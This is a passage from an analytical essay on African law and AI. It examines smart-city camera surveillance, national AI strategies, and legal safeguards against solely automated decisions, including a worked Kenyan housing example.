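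Mutuma disagrees with the Declaration about who should approve surveillance. He thinks a judge, an executive official or a combination of the two can work equally well, provided the authority is separate from the agency doing the surveillance, understands the technology, has enough resources and is qualified to rule on legality. Few ministers would be separate enough from their own police to meet the first condition. He also wants limits on how long systems store data that identifies people, and accountability for the companies that build them. He prefers binding legislation but accepts soft law and self-regulation until parliaments pass it, which is close to Ilori's argument for the Declaration.

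### Smart cameras in eleven countries

The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) examines facial recognition and number-plate recognition in public spaces. Researchers from Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe wrote reports on their own countries. Tony Roberts of the institute and Wairagala Wakabi, who heads CIPESA, edited the study. According to the institute, a typical surveillance package includes thousands of cameras and a control room from which security forces can follow people in real time.

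Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, reports the study's finding that Nigeria spent $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Ten of the countries studied had a total of 35,542 smart cameras in 2025, with no figure available for Zimbabwe. Chinese companies supplied most of the equipment, and soft loans from Chinese banks paid for much of it.

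These totals are rough, and real spending is probably higher. The national figures Ozibo lists add up to about $1.93 billion, a little less than the headline total, but they leave out Algeria and Rwanda. The accounts for the other nine countries are incomplete, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries the institute's announcement.

The researchers concluded that none of the eleven countries had a legal framework that could balance surveillance against rights. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, almost all lacked dedicated legislation on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. The study recommends such laws, a court warrant before surveillance, and oversight bodies separate from the government, the police and the judiciary. Ilori had asked for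 similar measures on interception five years earlier.

The researchers also found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime overall, even though they had been in place for five to ten years. Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage.

### The security case

Governments say they need the cameras to fight terrorism, kidnapping and violent crime. These threats are serious in parts of the continent, and a state that fails to protect people's lives also fails in its human rights duties. Mutuma adds that poorer countries can't develop without peace. He thinks the benefits of AI surveillance outweigh its drawbacks if governments deal with the concerns, and he warns against an alarmist response to foreign technology.

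Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified. But he objects to watching thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything, which he says discourages protest and criticism. The study found surveillance systems in Zambia and Senegal, where the researchers saw no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. It also found that cameras in Mozambique stood in areas where the political opposition was concentrated.

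Despite the crime findings, cameras might still deter offenders or give detectives leads that never appear in court records. But the limitation test requires the government to justify the restriction, and the government holds the arrest and crime data that would help it do so. Without better evidence, the security case supports searching footage for a particular suspect much more strongly than scanning everyone continuously.

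### Nigeria's cameras under the test

Ilori has not applied his test to Nigeria's cameras, so this application extends his work. It is also somewhat unclear what the country bought. The study attributes the $470 million to facial recognition and number-plate recognition. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, connects the sum to a national police communication system that also included video conferencing. The project involved the Chinese firms ZTE and Hikvision. Diarra (2026), in *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme*, reported in November 2026 that the House of Representatives was investigating a $460 million police camera network in the capital, possibly the same project.

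The cameras probably fail the legality test. The interception regulations Ilori examined apply to communications, and the study found no adequate framework for public surveillance. People could not tell from a general police power to prevent crime whose faces officers may search for or how long they may keep the results. Local measures can have an even weaker legal basis. In July 2026 a security squad in Edo State ordered businesses to install cameras by the end of the month, though the order's legal basis was in doubt, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

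Under Ilori's cumulative approach, a measure that fails one step fails the whole test, but a new law could repair this defect, so the other steps still matter. Fighting kidnapping is plainly a legitimate aim, but tracking critics is not. The ICIR's *Beyond security* (2026) reports evidence that Nigerian authorities use digital surveillance to silence dissent. A court would therefore have to look at both the cameras' official purpose and how the police use them.

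To show necessity, the government would have to explain what facial recognition adds to the tools it already has. Nigeria requires people to link their phone SIM cards to their national identity numbers, partly to help the police trace criminals, but the communications minister says kidnappers evade this by operating outside the standard networks. Cameras don't depend on a suspect's phone, so they could help, but only if they cover the places kidnappers use. Cameras concentrated in large cities would do little about abductions on rural roads.

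Whether the system is proportionate depends on how the police use it. Continuously identifying people with the 10,000 smart cameras the study counted, linked to the national identity register, would be very hard to defend. Searching briefly for named suspects and promptly deleting everyone else's data would be easier to defend.

Nigeria would also need a judge to approve face searches, a supervisor outside the government, and a duty to tell people like the Lagos market trader when the police have acted on a match. Legislators can use the House inquiry to ask about these safeguards as well as the money.

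## National AI strategies and accountability for automated decisions

African governments use software to decide who gets a home or a school place, but Ilori has written very little about that. His 2024 article suggests national AI plans but doesn't describe what they should contain. He came closest to discussing an automated decision in *Data protection in Africa and the COVID-19 pandemic*, where he cited a report that Nigeria's communications minister planned to mine SIM card and bank verification data to work out who was vulnerable. He treated this as a data protection problem and feared it could lead to discrimination for which nobody would be held accountable. He didn't ask whether an official should review the results.

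Ilori's analysis of the regulators who would have to supervise such a scheme is much more detailed, so readers have to infer his views on automated decisions mainly from that.

### What a strategy does in law

In a national AI strategy, a government sets priorities, assigns tasks to ministries and often promises legislation. Citizens can't normally sue a ministry for missing one of its targets. But courts in Kenya and South Africa may hold officials to a clear and specific promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. A pledge to test every public system for bias would therefore be easier to enforce in court than a pledge to promote fairness.

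*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) covers twenty countries as of October 2025. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest on the report's twelve-point scale. Ilori names Egypt among the governments that have blocked social media platforms and Ethiopia among those that harass and jail journalists, so a high score for AI policy is a poor guide to whether a government respects human rights.

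The number of binding AI laws in Africa depends on whether data protection laws are counted. Yilma and Wodajo, in *Strategy as Governance*, found in December 2025 that only a few states had turned their strategies into legislation. But 35 African countries recognise a right against automated decisions in their data protection laws, according to *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tara Davis notes in an article on South Africa that in most African states, these laws are the only binding domestic legislation on automated decisions.

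The strategies of the African Union, Kenya and Nigeria leave much to those laws. Ministers endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024, according to CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025. Nigeria followed in September with the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) from NCAIR, the government's centre for AI and robotics.

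All three strategies present rights mainly as principles. The continental strategy includes human rights and dignity among its guiding principles, Kenya's has ethics, equity and inclusion as a supporting theme, and Nigeria's has a pillar on responsible and ethical AI.

The African Union relies on its members to carry out the continental strategy, and the strategy's foreword urges them to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy". In Kenya, the information and communications ministry leads this work. In Nigeria, NCAIR is part of NITDA, the national information technology agency. NITDA was also the country's data protection regulator in 2020, and Ilori objected that members of the executive sat on its board. Nigeria has since moved data protection to a separate commission, so NITDA still promotes AI but no longer regulates personal data.

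None of the three strategies creates a duty that a person can enforce or a remedy that they can claim. The strategies also can't determine what the police may do with AI, which depends on legislation. Data protection laws often exempt security work. Kenya's act exempts processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest. South Africa's excludes security and policing to the extent that other legislation has adequate safeguards. Access Now's *Strengthening data protection in Africa* (2024) warns about broad exemptions of this kind. Someone wrongly flagged by a police system would do better to rely on the constitution and the limitation test than on any AI strategy.

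### The rule against solely automated decisions

Under the Malabo Convention, an organisation may not base a decision solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of a person if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them substantially. The rule has no exceptions of its own, but it doesn't require anyone to explain or reconsider a decision. A separate article lets people ask for enough information to evaluate and object to the processing. Ilori adds that African Union treaties don't automatically take effect in national law, so a state may have to pass legislation even after ratifying.

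South Africa's version is section 71 of its Protection of Personal Information Act. The table compares both with section 35 of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act. All three apply only to decisions with legal or other significant effects.

| | Malabo Convention | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated evaluation of personal aspects | Solely automated profiling, for example of creditworthiness, location or conduct | Any solely automated decision, including profiling |
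| Exceptions | None in the rule itself | Contracts, on conditions; laws or codes with safeguards | Contracts; laws with safeguards; consent |
| What the person learns | Information on request, under a general right | The underlying logic, in some contract cases | That the decision was solely automated |
| How the person can challenge it | Not specified | By making representations, in some contract cases | By asking for reconsideration or a new decision |

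Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a woman in Durban. The bank can use the exception for contracts, but because it turned her down, it must let her make representations and tell her enough about the system's logic to do so. "Your score was too low" would hardly be enough, while "two missed payments took you below the threshold" would give her something to dispute. If a law or code governs the decision instead, she gets whatever safeguards it contains, which may not include an explanation. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) examines this part of the act.

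The rule differs in other countries. Nigeria's 2023 act has exceptions for consent and legal obligations, according to Mondaq's *Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023*. Under Ghana's 2012 act, individuals must write to the organisation to demand that it not decide by automated means alone, which few people would know to do before a decision had gone against them.

The word "solely" is the weak point in all these rules. An official who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she sees only a score and needs a supervisor's permission to override it, she is merely confirming the software's decision. The organisation can still argue that the rule doesn't apply because a human made the decision.

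A judge could test that argument by asking whether the reviewer had the evidence, time and authority to change the result, and how often reviews led to changes. A low rate might only mean that the software is usually right, but it would be hard to believe in a review that had changed nothing in thousands of files. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling doesn't bind African judges, but they could read similar wording in their own countries' laws the same way.

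### Regulators without money or independence

An authority also has to enforce rules on automated decisions, and Ilori's 2020 paper is most useful on this point. He examined data protection in eight countries and found that several authorities depended on the governments they were supposed to supervise. Mauritius's authority was tied to the prime minister's office and couldn't fine offenders. He also noted that ministers in Ghana could give policy directions to the authority's governing body. Tunisia's law placed no obligations on public organisations, so no rule on automated decisions in it would have applied to ministries.

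African authorities were also short of money and staff. Ilori cited a report that they had between three and eleven staff. In July 2019 NITDA announced an investigation into Nigeria's immigration service, which had exposed a citizen's passport page on Twitter. Almost a year later NITDA had neither imposed a sanction nor published an update on the inquiry, and investigating an allocation algorithm would be far harder.

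Coverage has improved since Ilori counted 28 African states with a data protection law and 15 with a data protection authority. The IAPP now counts 39 and 33. But an authority can exist and still be ineffective, as Ilori pointed out again in 2024. Lukman Abdulrauf observes in *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* that almost all international data privacy instruments now require independent authorities.

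Automated decisions need an active regulator more than most data protection problems do. As with secret surveillance, the people affected often don't know they have anything to complain about, so the regulator has to open investigations without waiting for complaints. That takes money, and the government whose systems it would investigate often controls its budget.

Ilori recommends legal reform, sharing staff with research institutions, and joint investigations and complaint referrals between countries. He also suggests that authorities fund themselves partly from money raised in enforcing the law. This would make them less dependent on an unwilling government, but it would also give them a reason to pursue companies that can pay. Fining a ministry only moves public money from one budget to another. Kenya had an act but no data commissioner when Ilori wrote his paper, so the fines its commissioner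 issued in September 2023 were real progress, but they all went to private organisations: a digital lender, a nightspot and a school.

### A refused housing application in Kenya

Governments already use automated decisions for school places in South Africa and affordable housing in Kenya, according to CIPIT (2024). CIPIT (2023) described the Kenyan system as assessing applicants' creditworthiness from data collected about them. Kenya's parliament passed a new statute for the housing programme in March 2024, and it is unclear whether the software still works that way.

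Suppose an automated system refuses a divorced hairdresser in Kisumu whose customers pay in cash. Ilori has not written about this system, but the hairdresser would need many of the protections he wants for people under surveillance, including notice and an effective remedy.

Section 35 requires the housing agency to tell the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, if no official took part in the decision. A website message saying that her application was unsuccessful would not meet this requirement.

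The notice doesn't have to explain the refusal, but Kenya's constitution and its Fair Administrative Action Act entitle her to written reasons. If the agency gives none, a court can presume that it had no good reason. A useful explanation would say that the system found no regular bank deposits in the past six months, because she could then respond with her mobile money records.

The applicant can ask the agency to reconsider, or to make a new decision that isn't solely automated. The agency might say it needed the automated decision to enter into a contract with her. That exception lets software make the first decision, but on the most natural reading she can still ask for a new one. The official who makes the new decision should read the mobile money records and have the power to approve her.

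The agency might instead claim that an officer had approved every refusal. Section 35 would then probably not help her unless she could show that the officer's review was nominal. Administrative law would still help her, because her right to reasons and a fair procedure doesn't depend on whether software or an official made the decision. CIPIT argues that housing allocation is an administrative decision and open to constitutional challenge. Her position is therefore stronger than that of many people refused by a private lender's software.

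She can complain to the data commissioner, who has 90 days to finish investigating, and she can then appeal to the High Court. She could also ask the court to review the refusal as an administrative decision. By then another family may be living in the flat. An order to decide again would help her little unless the agency had kept her place in the queue or held back a similar home.

CIPIT says the algorithms should not discriminate by gender, race, age or marital status. The software could disadvantage women without using gender, for example by favouring regular salaries over cash earnings. Suppose it approves 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. An investigator would compare approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and savings. If a gap remains, the system is treating similar applicants differently. If the gap disappears, the financial criteria explain it, but they could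 still discriminate indirectly if irregular deposits do not reliably predict who will fail to pay.

The hairdresser can't run this check from her own file because it requires figures on thousands of applicants, which the agency holds. The commissioner, Kenya's equality commission or a court would have to obtain them. Underfunding the regulator does the most harm here, because she can pursue her other rights largely by herself.

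### Whether to regulate early

One objection is that African countries should build an AI industry before they regulate it. Computing power, local data and skilled engineers are scarce. Africa has only 2 per cent of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*. A small company in Lusaka that rents foreign computing power has little money left for lawyers, while a multinational can afford to comply. Early rules could therefore strengthen the foreign companies on which African governments already depend. Many governments seem receptive to the promise of growth. Yilma and Wodajo find that recent African AI policies put considerable emphasis on opportunities.

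A rights-based approach can answer much of this by tying duties to what a system does to people. People refused homes by an automated system are owed a hearing, and the ministry that uses the system bears most of the cost. An app that recognises cassava disease from a photograph of a leaf requires no such hearing. Ilori rejected a similar trade-off during the pandemic, when he argued that governments had to protect both public health and personal data.

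This answer is incomplete. A small lender may pay nearly as much as a large bank to assess its software for bias. The African Charter also includes a right to development, so a government can also cite human rights to defend lighter rules. Human rights law doesn't provide data centres or engineers, or determine how much a poor country should spend on them rather than on a regulator.

Others argue that governments can adapt the laws they have. In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, Arthur Sidney (2026) writes that data protection law, limits on automated decisions and procurement standards already regulate AI across the continent. He sees the main risk as "governance without power", meaning rules without the leverage to enforce them. The African Union's strategy also starts with amending and applying existing laws, and Ilori's approach fits well with doing so.

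Adapting existing law could also ease the staff shortage. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* proposes that overstretched authorities draw on sector regulators, as South Africa's act allows through codes of conduct for particular industries. A central bank, for instance, probably knows more about credit scoring than a data protection office with five employees. But Ilori warned in 2020 that overlapping regulators in Nigeria could cause confusion, so a government would have to specify which regulator handles each complaint.

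Kenya's data commissioner has drafted guidance on how the 2019 act applies to AI. Kambua objects in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya’s Draft Guidance Notes on AI* that the draft cites only national laws. Ilori would probably object too, given his emphasis on regional standards.

Even with good guidance, data protection law has limits. Davis explains that AI systems reuse data for purposes people never agreed to, and draw inferences about people who never consented. Nokuthula Olorunju wants South Africa to replace its "wait-and-see" approach with a binding constitutional framework for AI, according to IT-Online's account of her University of Cape Town doctoral thesis.

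A new act would take years and need the same regulators. Governments have more immediate leverage when they buy a system. A ministry can refuse to buy from a foreign supplier unless the contract guarantees records of each decision, reasons an applicant can understand, and access for independent auditors. If it signs without those terms, it may later owe a refused applicant an explanation that only the supplier could give.
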